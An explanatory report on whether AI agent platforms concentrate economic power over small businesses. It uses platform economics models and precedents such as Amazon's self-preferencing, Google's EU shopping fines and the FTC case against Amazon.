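# Will AI agent platforms centralize power while appearing to empower small actors?

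## What are AI agent platforms, and what would it mean for them to centralize power?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks with little human direction. A chatbot asked about a refund explains the refund policy, while an agent can look up the order, send the money back and correct the stock count. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, all sell agents, as do many firms that build on those companies' models. Some agents also connect users with other businesses. For example, a shopper describes what she wants, and the agent names a few shops. An agent service that stands between users and businesses in this way is an agent platform.

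These services let very small firms do work that used to need a staff, but only a few companies own the services. This raises the question of whether agents could centralize power while appearing to spread it. Centralizing power here means a lasting shift of economic or political control to a few people or organisations, with fewer checks on them. A company that gets rich by leading its market for a year but then loses its customers to a rival has not centralized power in this sense.

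### One shop, seven layers

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes the AI industry as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Each layer generally depends on the ones beneath it. For agents, it helps to divide the top of the stack further into the harness, the agent, the user interface and the merchant.

A two-person shop that sells refurbished sewing machines online might use one agent to write and fix the code for its web store and another to answer customers. Some of its sales might come from shoppers who ask an agent what to buy.

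The owners have probably never thought about chips or the data centers that cloud companies rent to AI firms, but changes there can still affect them. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a US Federal Trade Commission investigation, which found that a large cloud company had put the needs of its partner, a big model developer, ahead of a startup's access to leading chips. If the shop's customer-service agent had come from that startup, the owners might have noticed slow replies and never learned why.

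The model is the layer above the cloud. A model supplier sells other businesses access to its model through an API, which lets one company's software use another's service. The supplier sets the price and usage limits, decides when to retire old versions, and can end access. In June 2025, after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a startup with a popular coding agent, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to Claude models. A shop whose web store depended on Windsurf and Claude would have had less than a week to find an alternative.

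An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Whoever builds the harness usually picks the model too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine of the 30 explicitly let customers choose among model providers, and seven had published harness code. The agents in HubSpot, a sales and marketing service, select a model automatically and support only OpenAI's. A shop that runs its customer service on HubSpot therefore depends on OpenAI without having a contract with it. If OpenAI raised its prices, the shop would pay more only if HubSpot raised its own.

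The user interface comes next. This is the chat window, browser or messaging app where a person types a request. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Going Headless?* that the company that owns the interface has three ways to hurt the firms whose tools it carries. Without their consent, it can build its own version of a tool, change which tools its agent uses first, and learn from the traffic which functions customers want and where they give up. Hydari and Muzaffar are writing about makers of specialised software for accountants and lawyers, but the point also applies to the sewing-machine shop, which an agent may or may not include among its three suggestions. Open technical standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data, make it easier to plug a tool in, but the owner of the interface still decides how often the agent uses it.

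The shop may also encounter this layer as a seller. Meta now offers a Business Agent that answers customers' questions, manages bookings and processes transactions inside WhatsApp. In Open Forum's *Who are the agents working for?*, management lecturer Guy Bate grants that small firms get a service once reserved for banks and airlines. But he worries that Meta gains influence over what customers hear and which products they see recommended, and that it gets a record of where they hesitate.

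Merchants also have some control over agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points out that existing law and terms of service give online platforms and cloud security companies almost unlimited discretion to block agents. The owners could in principle turn agents away from their store, though they may not be able to afford the lost sales. If they sell through a large marketplace, the marketplace makes that choice for them.

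In practice, the owners will see one or two bills rather than seven layers. For example, OpenAI offers small businesses a single subscription that includes built-in agents, a coding tool and connections to the apps they already use.

### Selling an input and standing in the middle

The word "platform" is ambiguous. Ramzanali and Rajan call AI models a platform because other firms build products on them. Economists who study multi-sided markets use the word more narrowly, for something that serves two or more groups that each value the others' presence.

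*Multi-Sided Platforms* (Hagiu and Wright, 2011) defines a platform by two requirements that matter for agents. First, the organisation must create most of its value by letting distinct types of customers interact directly, so that the customers, not the organisation, control the key terms of the deal. Second, each type of customer must have made a conscious decision to join. eBay meets both requirements because buyers and sellers sign up and trade with each other. A supermarket fails the first because it buys goods and resells them on its own terms. E Ink fails the second. Its screen technology connected readers with publishers through Amazon's Kindle and competing devices, but only the device makers dealt with E Ink, so Hagiu and Wright call it an input supplier.

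Anthropic is in E Ink's position when it sells Claude to the maker of the shop's coding agent. People who buy the shop's sewing machines don't deal with Anthropic and would not notice if the agent's maker switched to another model. ChatGPT is closer to eBay's position when it sends a shopper to the store, but it fits the definition fully only if the shop chose to join, for example by connecting its catalogue. Many shops will appear in an agent's answers without signing up. The term "agent platform" covers those cases too, because a shop can come to rely on referrals it never agreed to.

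The difference matters because it determines how a dependent business (a firm that relies on a platform or model supplier to make its product or reach its customers) can respond. If its model supplier is bad, it can switch to another. Switching may be tedious and the new model may be worse, but the firm can still reach its customers. If an agent platform drops the shop from its suggestions, a better model doesn't help, because the shoppers are still on the platform.

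Whether agent platforms centralize power also depends on whom the agents work for. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between the parties as a matchmaker does. They expect that by default the successful agents will be go-betweens that serve the companies controlling them. A shopper may well assume her agent is a representative when it is a go-between that favours whichever shops pay its owner, which gives the owner control. A representative might also be hard on a shop, because it will look for the cheapest sewing machine, but that is competition and gives the agent's owner no control.

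Some companies hold both positions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell models to firms that make agents and also run their own agents, so they sometimes compete with their customers. Windsurf, for example, bought its main input from Anthropic while Anthropic was selling a coding agent called Claude Code. For mixed cases, Hagiu and Wright advise examining the relevant part of the organisation rather than the whole, and expecting a continuum. Asking what a given business gets from OpenAI, and whether it could get the same thing elsewhere, is more useful than asking whether OpenAI "is a platform", because the first two questions can usually be answered.

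### Two meanings of empowerment

OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) reports that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to help plan, start, run or grow a business. *Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT* (Wadman, 2026), the OpenAI analysis behind that figure, calls this "economic empowerment", meaning that more people have access to capabilities. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) similarly argues that agents may come to resemble income and wealth, which people can use to get more of what they value, whatever their aims. Unlike money in the bank, however, an agent comes from a supplier who can change how it works from one month to the next.

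Power can also mean bargaining position, which is how well placed a business is to negotiate, refuse, or leave. A business can become more capable while its bargaining position weakens, as the following made-up example shows.

Suppose the sewing-machine shop earned $60,000 a year before it used an agent and now earns $100,000, before paying the agent's fee. A rival agent would leave the owners with $90,000 after its own fee, but switching would cost them $5,000 in the first year. Looking one year ahead, they will pay their current agent up to $15,000 before they leave. Two years later the shop earns $110,000 before the fee, but the agent now holds every customer's history and all the rules the owners have taught it, so switching would cost $25,000. If the rival's offer is unchanged, they will now pay up to $45,000. The shop is more capable than ever, but its supplier could charge three times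 as much without losing it. Even at $45,000, the owners would keep $65,000, which is more than they earned before using an agent, so they could truthfully tell a survey that AI had helped them.

The two kinds of empowerment sometimes rise together. *What 1,000 small business owners taught us about AI* (Ochman, 2026) describes a five-person trucking compliance firm in Tennessee that had lost 60% of its clients in a downturn and then got 30 days' notice from its main software vendor. The team rebuilt the system with Claude, and the error rate on its fuel tax filings fell from 7% to zero. Ochman runs Anthropic's small-business arm in the United States and had reason to choose success stories, but the firm did escape a vendor that could have closed it. How independent the firm is now depends on whether the new system is ordinary code that it can run anywhere or calls Claude for every filing,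 which Ochman does not say.

*AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in* (Sobrado, 2026) argues that AI now does the tedious work of switching software vendors, so small firms can negotiate harder with all their vendors. This is plausible for accounting packages and booking systems, but it applies less clearly to the company that supplies the AI. A shop could gain bargaining power with its old vendors while losing it with its AI supplier.

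### The claim as a chain

The claim that agent platforms will centralize power while appearing to empower small actors breaks down into six conditions:

1. Small actors gain real capability from agents.
2. They come to depend on a few suppliers.
3. Leaving those suppliers is costly.
4. The suppliers profit from using their position.
5. Neither rivals nor law stop them.
6. The resulting control reaches beyond the market.

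The full claim is true only if all six conditions hold. If only the last one fails, the result is a serious but familiar monopoly problem. If small actors gain nothing, power might still concentrate, but the process wouldn't look like empowerment. The conditions may also all hold for model suppliers but not for agent platforms, or the reverse.

Four million people consulting ChatGPT about a business doesn't show that their businesses are doing any better. If small firms with agents had the same sales, survival rates and owners' incomes as similar firms without them, that would count against the claim that agents help small firms.

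The market for agents is already concentrated, which supports the claim that small firms will depend on a few platforms. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, from the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence), reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market in May 2026. The claim would be weaker if small firms spread their work over several suppliers, or ran open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and use without the developer's servers. Large firms already do some of this. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) reports that the share of enterprises running three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%, but a two-person shop is unlikely to maintain three. Shops depend little on agents to reach customers so far. The authority's press release, *AI agents*, puts agents' share of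 traffic to e-commerce sites at under 5%. Most shops can ignore agent platforms if the share stays near that level, but the press release says it could reach 20% to 25% by 2030.

Switching costs are what a customer loses in money, time, data or quality by changing supplier. Kapoor and colleagues expect them to be high for agents, because an agent that has learned a user's habits over years will serve that user better than a new one can. If large numbers of users moved to a rival, taking their records with them and losing little quality, that would be good evidence against this prediction.

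A company can also hold power without using it, because it values growth or reputation more. Suppliers would show such restraint if they kept prices and access steady for customers who cannot easily leave, and treated rival products like their own, even after investors started asking for profits. A single cut-off proves little either way. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, it cited limited capacity and not wanting to sell Claude to OpenAI, but a wish to favour Claude Code would have led to the same decision.

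Competition and law can limit the power of agent platforms. The OECD finds that competition among foundation models, the general-purpose models on which agents run, has been lively over the past three years, but that structural risks persist in other layers of the industry. Even lively competition may not be enough. Ramzanali and Rajan warn of a "serial monopoly", in which each leader holds power briefly and dependent firms suffer under one after another. The claim that agent platforms centralize power would be weaker if suppliers that worsened their terms promptly lost customers, or if regulators reversed the change in time to matter. The European Commission has already ordered interim measures against Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for competing AI assistants.

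The largest step in the argument is from market power to political power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) imagines a society in which people need AI systems controlled by a handful of corporations in order to take part. Governments could also use this control without owning the systems. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes the US Department of Justice asking Apple to remove apps the department dislikes from the App Store, and so doing through a private company what it could not do directly. Evidence would count against this last condition if it showed that people shut out of an agent platform lost some sales or convenience but could still find work, news and public services elsewhere, and that companies or courts regularly refused government requests to remove someone.

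## What does the economics of platforms predict about who captures the gains?

A shopping agent is more useful to merchants when more shoppers use it, and to shoppers when it can buy from more merchants. Economists call this a cross-side network effect. Belleflamme and Peitz (2016), in *Platforms and network effects*, contrast it with the effect in a telephone network, where each caller gains from having more people to call. The division of gains among an agent platform's owner, shoppers and merchants depends largely on how strong the cross-side effects are and how many platforms each group uses.

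A company that starts such a service has to attract both groups, and neither has much reason to join before the other. The usual solution is to charge one group little or nothing and make money from the other. Rochet and Tirole (2002), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, list examples from many industries. Makers of video game consoles treat gamers as a loss leader and collect royalties from game developers. Shopping malls give shoppers free parking and charge the shops. But the companies behind computer operating systems did the opposite, attracting software developers with cheap tools and charging users.

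The low price makes sense because a customer on one side brings in revenue from the other. Suppose a card payment costs the card company 10 cents to process and the merchant pays 8 cents of that. One more payment by a cardholder then costs the company only 2 cents. Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, show that the company sets its cardholder price using this net cost rather than the full cost. If merchants will accept a higher charge, each extra cardholder becomes more valuable, so the company has a reason to charge cardholders less. An agent can therefore be free for people on one side and expensive for those on the other.

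### When everyone uses one platform

The economist Mark Armstrong published a model in 2006 that puts a number on the discount. Two platforms compete for two groups, and every member of each group joins exactly one platform, which economists call single-homing. In the version that Jullien, Pavan and Rysman (2021) restate in *Two-sided Markets, Pricing, and Network Effects*, the two groups are of equal size and the price to group 1 is, in Armstrong's letters:

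p₁ = f₁ + t₁ − α₂

p₁ is what each member of group 1 pays to join, and f₁ is the cost of serving that member. The term t₁ measures how strongly members of group 1 prefer one platform to the other for its own sake. If t₁ is large, few of them leave over a small price rise, so each platform can charge more above its cost. The last term, α₂, is the benefit a member of group 2 gets from dealing with an additional member of group 1.

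Let group 1 be shoppers and group 2 merchants. When a shopper switches agents, the new agent becomes more attractive to merchants by α₂ and the old one becomes less attractive by the same amount, so the gap between them widens by twice α₂. The new agent's owner can raise its merchant price by that amount without losing any merchants. It has half the merchants, so it collects α₂ in total. Competition for shoppers then forces both owners to pass that sum on to shoppers as a discount.

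Suppose serving a shopper costs $1 a month, t₁ is $4 and α₂ is $6. The price is $1 + $4 − $6 = −$1, so each platform would pay shoppers $1 a month to join. In practice, it would probably charge nothing and add free features. The same formula gives the merchants' price, with the groups reversed. If serving a merchant costs $1, t₂ is $8 and shoppers gain $2 from an additional merchant, each merchant pays $1 + $8 − $2 = $7.

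Now suppose the agents get better at matching and α₂ rises to $7. The shoppers' price falls by another dollar, while the merchants' price stays at $7 because it doesn't depend on α₂. The platforms earn less. When two platforms compete and both groups single-home, the customers get the gains from better matching, contrary to the centralization claim.

This result assumes that the two platforms are similar in quality but different enough in character that neither takes the whole market, and that everyone joins one of them. It also depends on the number of platforms. With three, the discount for cross-side benefits is half as large, according to a generalisation that Jullien and colleagues report, because a shopper who joins one platform weakens each rival by less.

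### The competitive bottleneck

Merchants can usually list their products with several agents at once, which economists call multi-homing, while many shoppers may settle on the one agent that knows their tastes. Armstrong called the result a competitive bottleneck. To reach a shopper who uses only one agent, a merchant has to go through that agent, even if the merchant has joined many others. Each platform competes hard for shoppers and then charges merchants monopoly prices for access to the ones it wins.

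In *Two-sided markets, competitive bottlenecks and exclusive contracts*, Armstrong and Wright (2007) derive this pattern instead of assuming it. It arises when sellers see the platforms as interchangeable but buyers do not. The platforms then compete for sellers only indirectly, by subsidising buyers, and the sellers keep none of the gains from trade.

The same thing can happen to buyers. Rochet and Tirole imagine two platforms, one buyer who uses both, and two sellers who each use only one because joining is costly. Each platform has a monopoly on access to its seller. Although the buyer can use both platforms, she pays the full value of every transaction in fees, and the sellers take all the net gains.

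A platform can charge merchants high fees without making its owner rich. In the bottleneck model, the owner sets the merchant price to maximise the combined gains of the platform and its shoppers, ignoring merchants' losses, so the price is too high and too few merchants join. But if several agents compete for shoppers, much of the money may go to shoppers as free subscriptions, discounts or better service. The platform's owner would then be deciding how much money moves from small businesses to consumers. The owner could earn modest profits and still have a great deal of control over which businesses reach which shoppers.

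The model also has exceptions. Operating systems have often been cheap for developers who write for several of them and expensive for users who own one. Merchants who can easily do without an extra sales channel will drop out when the fee rises, which limits how much a platform can charge. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the effect of multi-homing on prices and welfare is ambiguous in general, since merchants who multi-home pay more for access but also reach more people.

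### One merchant, ten buyers

A hypothetical merchant has ten potential buyers and earns $10 on each sale. Without agents, six of them find the shop, and the merchant earns $60. Then an agent brings all ten, and the merchant earns $100 before the agent's fee. The fee the merchant will accept depends on how many buyers would still come directly if the merchant refused to pay it.

Suppose an AI agent brings a merchant ten sales, each earning $10 before the agent's fee. If six of those shoppers would still come without the agent, the merchant can earn $60 by refusing, so it accepts any fee up to $4 a sale. After a few years, shoppers may have lost the habit of looking for shops themselves. If only one would still come directly, refusing leaves the merchant with $10, so it accepts up to $9 a sale.

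| Buyers who would still come directly | Earnings if the merchant refuses | Highest fee per sale it accepts | Earnings at that fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $60 | $4 | $60 |
| 4 | $40 | $6 | $40 |
| 1 | $10 | $9 | $10 |

In the last row, the merchant makes ten sales instead of six but earns $10 instead of $60. The platform's owner collects $90, of which only $40 comes from sales the agent created. The other $50 is money the merchant used to earn by itself. The owner would still collect $90 if it charged only for the nine buyers who wouldn't have come directly, at $10 per sale.

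The owner can charge these maximum fees only if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the two sides instead split the gains from their deal evenly, the merchant would get $80 with six direct buyers, which is more than it made before agents existed. With one direct buyer, it would get $55. That is slightly less than it made before agents, even though it bargains as well as the owner, because it has lost most of its direct buyers.

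Merchants have a reason to join even if this is where it leads, because a merchant who stays out loses the agent's sales and still can't stop shoppers from moving to the agent. Each merchant that joins makes the agent a little more useful, which draws shoppers away from every shop's own website. If all merchants refused together, shoppers would have to keep visiting their sites, but small shops have no easy way to arrange that, and competition law may forbid them to try.

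The example leaves out competition between merchants. Belleflamme and Toulemonde (2016), in *Who benefits from increased competition among sellers on B2C platforms?*, add it to Armstrong's single-homing model. They find that buyers and sellers both prefer products to be as different as possible, while platforms prefer them to be alike. If agent platforms also prefer similar products, a shop's best protection may be to sell something that shoppers ask for by name.

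### What would lower the fee

Suppose five of the nine buyers who no longer come directly also use a second agent, which charges $2 a sale. If the merchant leaves the first agent, it keeps one direct sale worth $10 and five sales through the second agent worth $8 each, for a total of $50. The most it will pay the first agent therefore falls from $9 to $5 a sale. If all nine buyers used both agents, the most it would pay is $1.80 a sale.

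Payment cards work in a similar way. Rochet and Tirole explain that when Visa charges merchants less, merchants are more tempted to turn down the more expensive American Express card, provided many of its holders also carry a Visa. Merchants can credibly refuse American Express because these shoppers multi-home.

A rival agent helps a merchant less if it has its own separate set of loyal shoppers. The merchant then needs both agents, and a low fee at one doesn't reduce the fee at the other. The rival does help if shoppers will switch agents when they can't find a particular shop. Some shoppers will do that for a famous brand, but the two-person sewing-machine shop probably can't count on it, since most of its buyers will accept whatever similar machine their agent finds.

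Agents could make it easier to use several services. *The Agentic Economy*, a 2025 paper by Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft, argues that agents which talk directly to businesses' own agents could lower switching costs and bring fierce competition among intermediaries, reducing their profits. Software can compare five booking sites even when a person might not. Merchants benefit from this only if shoppers' agents are free to deal with any business. The paper also describes "agentic walled gardens", where a few companies provide free assistants and restrict which businesses they can reach. The assistant would then replace the booking site as the bottleneck.

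Merchants could also show the fee to shoppers. If the sewing-machine shop charged $9 more for orders placed through an expensive agent, shoppers would have a reason to order directly or try another agent. Rochet and Tirole define a two-sided market as one where the split of a given total charge between the sides affects the number of transactions. If buyers and sellers could freely adjust the price between them, the split wouldn't matter. Card networks have often banned surcharges, and a similar ban by an agent platform would hide its fee in the prices everyone pays.

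The example would change most if the agent were loyal to its user. Suppose the shopper pays for the agent, and it recommends the merchant whenever the merchant has the best offer. All ten buyers then come whether or not the merchant pays a fee, so it has no reason to pay one. The agent will also compare prices, which might cut the merchant's earnings to $7 a sale, or $70 in total. The merchant still earns more than it did before agents existed, and the shoppers save $30. If comparison pushed earnings below $6 a sale, the merchant would be worse off than before agents, but the money it lost would go to its customers rather than to a gatekeeper, a firm that others must go through to reach customers.

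### Investing first and paying later

Joining a platform often requires spending that a business can't recover if it leaves. Suppose a shop spends $3,000 to connect its stock list and checkout to one agent, expecting $5,000 in extra profit before fees and a fee of $1,000. After that, the $3,000 is gone whether the shop stays or leaves, so it will pay any fee up to $5,000. The agent's owner can raise the fee to almost that amount, leaving the shop nearly $3,000 worse off than if it had never joined. Economists call this hold-up. A shop that expects it won't connect, and the two sides lose a $2,000 gain they could have shared.

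The owner therefore has some reason to limit its own future choices. Rochet and Tirole describe how console makers do this. A developer has to write a game before it knows how many people will buy the console, and the console maker could later set a high price for the console and leave the developer with few customers. Console makers take a royalty of $7 or $8 on each game and sell the console at or below cost, so they earn money only if many games are sold. A commission on sales gives the owner of an agent platform a similar reason to want sales, but the owner could still raise the commission unless a long contract or a rule prevented it.

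Makers of agents can suffer hold-up too. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model a user who authorises an agent to operate her account on someone else's platform, such as a marketplace. The user spends time setting up her workflow, and the agent's maker adapts its software to the platform. If the platform's owner can then block the agent at will, the user and the maker both invest too little. In the model, giving users an unconditional right to use agents reduces that problem but leaves other people to bear some security and privacy costs. The sewing-machine shop could therefore be harmed by a veto from either its agent platform or its marketplace.

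Switching costs have a similar effect even when no one breaks a promise. They would let the sewing-machine shop's supplier raise its price without losing the shop. Companies that expect to profit from this later will compete for new customers now, sometimes by selling below cost. In principle the early discount can make up for the later overcharge. In the ten-buyer example, though, a year without fees leaves the merchant $40 better off than before agents, and a year at $9 a sale leaves it $50 worse off, so one free year doesn't make up for even one expensive year. Merchants who open after the free year get no discount.

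How long the expensive years last depends on whether the market tips, meaning that one platform ends up with nearly everyone. In an example from Belleflamme and Peitz, a service costs $1.50, and each person values it at between $0 and $1 for its own sake, plus $2 times the share of the population that uses it. If no one has joined, the service is worth at most $1 to anyone, so no one joins. If everyone has joined, even the least keen person gets $2 of value, so everyone stays. An even split is also possible but unstable, because a few more users would make joining worthwhile for others, and a few departures would lead others to leave.

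When two platforms compete for two similar groups, they can share the market if t is larger than α in Armstrong's formula, meaning that people care more about the differences between the platforms than about who else uses them. Jullien and colleagues report that only one platform survives if α is larger. They list four things that can prevent this tipping: differences between platforms, multi-homing, congestion, and compatibility that lets users of one platform deal with users of another.

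Whether agents meet the conditions for tipping depends on the service. A person using a coding agent gains little from other people's use of it, apart from shared add-ons and advice. A shopping agent that reads any public website also has weak cross-side effects, because merchants don't have to join for shoppers to find them. The effects become stronger if shoppers come to expect live stock levels, checkout and returns inside the agent, since those usually require the merchant's cooperation. These features would make a shopping agent most convenient, but they are also the most likely to tip the market.

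Economists disagree about how secure a platform is once it has won the market. In some of the models that Jullien and colleagues review, a newcomer with a better platform wins by accepting losses at first, because it has more to gain from leading the market than the incumbent does. To do this, it must be able to finance large losses. In other models, where companies are patient and compete indefinitely, a worse incumbent keeps the market forever because rivals expect it to answer any challenge with prices below cost.

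An incumbent can also "harvest" its position by charging a high price and keeping only the customers who value its network most, which leaves room for a second, smaller platform to serve the rest. A platform that attracts businesses first and charges them later therefore faces a limit on its fees, but that limit may be high. In the ten-buyer example, the merchant would earn $60 before agents, $100 while the agent is free and $10 once the fee reaches $9, and it would never gain by leaving.

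### Model suppliers

A company that only sells access to a model, by contrast, has no bottleneck to exploit, because it doesn't control anyone's access to shoppers. The maker of a customer-service agent cares about the model's quality and price, and hardly at all about how many other firms buy it. As with the sewing-machine shop and its agent, the supplier's pricing power comes from being better than the next supplier and from the cost of switching.

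If rival models are equally good and easy to swap, their price falls towards the cost of running them. The gains then go to agent makers and, if those makers compete with each other, to the shops that use the agents. But a model supplier with no close rival can take most of the gains, even if thousands of competing agent makers build on its model.

Another problem arises when the model supplier also sells its own agent. It could refuse to sell its model to rival agent makers, charge them more, or give them slower access than its own product gets. Antitrust lawyers call it foreclosure when a firm shuts competitors out of supplies or customers they need. The fear is that a company with a strong position in models will use it to gain a strong position in agents.

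Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago answered this kind of argument by saying that a product yields only one monopoly profit, which the owner of the essential part can collect through the price of that part. Suppose customers will pay $100 a month for an independent coding agent and $90 for the model supplier's own, which isn't quite as good. Either agent costs $30 a month per customer to provide, plus $20 to run the model. The supplier can charge the independent maker up to $70 for the model and earn $50 per customer. If it cuts the maker off and sells its own agent, it earns only $40, so it does better by continuing to supply the maker.

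The argument is sound under its assumptions, one of which is that the supplier can charge the most the independent maker would pay. Suppose the supplier instead publishes one price for all developers, which works out at $35 per customer. It then earns $15 from selling the model but would earn $40 by replacing the agent maker, so it gains by cutting the maker off. It can also gain by doing so if it wants something that the price of the model doesn't cover, such as records of how people use the agent. *The Economics of Platforms* (Jullien and Sand-Zantman, 2020) links many of the new opportunities for anti-competitive conduct in multi-sided markets to imperfections in prices and contracts.

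If the owner of an agent platform can charge merchants $9 a sale, it has little reason to open its own, worse shop. If a law caps the fee at $2, the owner may earn more by recommending its own products. A fee cap without a rule on recommendations could therefore leave merchants paying lower fees but reaching fewer buyers.

The Chicago argument also assumes that the independent maker will never threaten the supplier's model business. But the maker of a popular agent might move its customers to a rival model or finance a model of its own. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this happens after a year, leaving the supplier with no earnings in the second year. Over two years, the supplier can expect $75 per customer if it sells to the independent maker and $80 if it cuts the maker off at the start. It therefore gains by giving up $10 per customer in the first year to protect its position in the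 second.

The economist Michael Whinston identified another weakness in 1990, studying firms that sell two products only as a bundle. If rivals need a certain number of customers to cover their fixed costs, a monopolist in one product can use bundling to take those customers and drive the rivals out of the market for the other. An independent agent maker with large development costs could be vulnerable in this way. If it loses access to one model, its survival might depend on keeping enough customers while it switches to another.

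All of this assumes that customers can't easily replace the supplier's model. If three suppliers offer models of similar quality and one cuts off an agent maker, the agent maker can buy from another, and the first supplier loses a customer without removing a competitor. Concern about foreclosure is therefore strongest where one model is clearly better than the others for a particular task, or where an agent maker has built so much around one model that switching is impractical.

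## How have earlier platforms treated the businesses that depended on them?

Economic theory predicts that a platform which has won its users can charge businesses heavily for reaching them, but it can't show how often platforms do so. Many businesses depended on Amazon, Google, Apple, Twitter and Reddit before AI agents became common, and there is a good deal of evidence about how these companies treated them. Much of it comes from lawsuits and public quarrels, which stable commissions rarely provoke, so it leans towards bad behaviour.

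### Who comes first in the results

Self-preferencing means that a platform treats its own products better than the rival products it carries. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) tested for this in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* by having frequent Amazon shoppers install a browser extension that recorded what they saw. In 3,019 searches by 184 people, Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, appeared about six places higher than other products in the same results.

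Part of that lead exists because Amazon's own products tend to be cheap and well reviewed. Once the economists controlled for price, ratings, delivery speed and relevance to the search, the lead shrank to about four places. Sellers who paid for a sponsored listing moved up between six and seven places. Amazon's brands therefore got the equivalent of more than half that boost for free, though the figure fell to about 30% in some versions of the analysis.

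These differences probably matter, because in 72% of searches the shopper never went past the first page. But Farronato and colleagues couldn't see how often people clicked on or bought each product, and a high purchase rate might justify a high rank. No Amazon brand appeared in four out of five searches. The answer also depends on the measure, since research on how visible offers were across whole marketplaces, rather than in single searches, found almost no self-preferencing on three of Amazon's international sites.

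Even where the favouritism is real, it may not hurt shoppers. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 1,579 people chose household products on Amazon while a browser extension hid Amazon's brands from some of them. The economists used these choices to model shoppers' preferences, then simulated moving Amazon's brands down to the positions that their observable characteristics would justify. Shoppers came out slightly worse off, because many of them like those brands and benefit from seeing them near the top. (Fradkin went to work for Amazon in August 2025, after the team had completed the research.) However, the simulation measures only the effect on shoppers, and sellers who are pushed down the rankings lose sales even if shoppers are happy with Amazon's brands.

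Google did far more damage to comparison shopping sites, which list prices from many shops and relied on its search engine for much of their traffic. Google launched its own comparison service, Froogle, in Europe in 2004, and it did poorly at first. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), Google began in 2008 to put its own service at or near the top of its search results, while its general ranking rules pushed rival services down. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on page four, and the first result on page two gets only about 1% of clicks.

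The Commission found that traffic to certain rival sites had suddenly dropped by 85% in the United Kingdom, 80% in France and up to 92% in Germany, and concluded that nothing else could explain the drops. Some sites won back part of their traffic, but never all of it. Traffic to Google's own service in the United Kingdom grew 45-fold after the practice began. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion.

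The EU's highest court upheld Google's €2.4 billion fine in 2024, 16 years after the conduct began. But *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) explains that a dominant company doesn't automatically break the law by favouring its own service. Google lost because of the particular market and the way it had discriminated. Google told Euronews (2024) that changes it made in 2017 had since produced billions of clicks for more than 800 comparison services.

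A newer EU law, the Digital Markets Act, sets special duties for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. It bans them from favouring their own services in rankings, and the European Commission doesn't have to prove that the favouritism had any effect (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining self-preferencing*). In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under this law. Of that, €460 million was for giving Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominence in search than similar results from other companies, and €430 million concerned its app store (European Commission, 2026, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*).

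The 2026 fine is weaker evidence than the 2017 decision that any business was harmed, because the new law requires no proof of harm. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, complained in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the law forces Google to remove search features Europeans love, such as instant pricing. Google has also proposed ways to apply the 2026 decision to AI Overviews and AI Mode, the parts of its search engine that answer in AI-written text, and is still discussing those proposals with the Commission.

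### Raising the price of access

A platform's take rate is the share of a sale that it keeps, counting commissions, advertising and other charges. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, the agency said that Amazon's take rate was close to half for many sellers. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, accused Amazon in the Los Angeles Times (2023) of exploiting a monopoly over hundreds of thousands of businesses that rely on it to reach shoppers. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, replied that an FTC victory would mean higher prices, slower deliveries and fewer options for small businesses. Some of the money pays for storage and delivery, which sellers would otherwise have to buy elsewhere.

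A shop that pays high fees on one site would normally offer a lower price on another, but the FTC says Amazon stops sellers from doing so. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) summarises the agency's account. Until 2019, Amazon's contracts openly banned sellers from offering discounts elsewhere. Since 2015, Amazon has also had a system that searches other sites for lower prices. If it finds one, it disqualifies the seller's offer from the Buy Box, the part of a product page where most shoppers click to buy.

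Suppose the two-person sewing-machine shop sells a machine on Amazon for $200, pays $80 in fees and keeps $120. Ignoring delivery costs, it could charge $150 on its own site, earn $30 more and save the customer $50. But if it would then lose the Buy Box and most of its Amazon sales, it will probably charge $200 in both places. Customers then pay for Amazon's fees even when they shop elsewhere, much as they pay for card fees when a card network bans surcharges. The FTC and the states suing with it say this costs American consumers more than $11 billion a year, while Amazon says its pricing rules are about customer trust.

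No court has yet decided the FTC's case against Amazon. Judge John Chun let it go ahead but dismissed a few of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). Both sides filed their last pretrial answers in November 2026, and a trial without a jury is due to start on March 29, 2027. That date may slip, because a California judge has called the January start of a parallel state trial unrealistic (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026) reports sellers' complaints that Amazon's fees and policies have become worse since the FTC sued.

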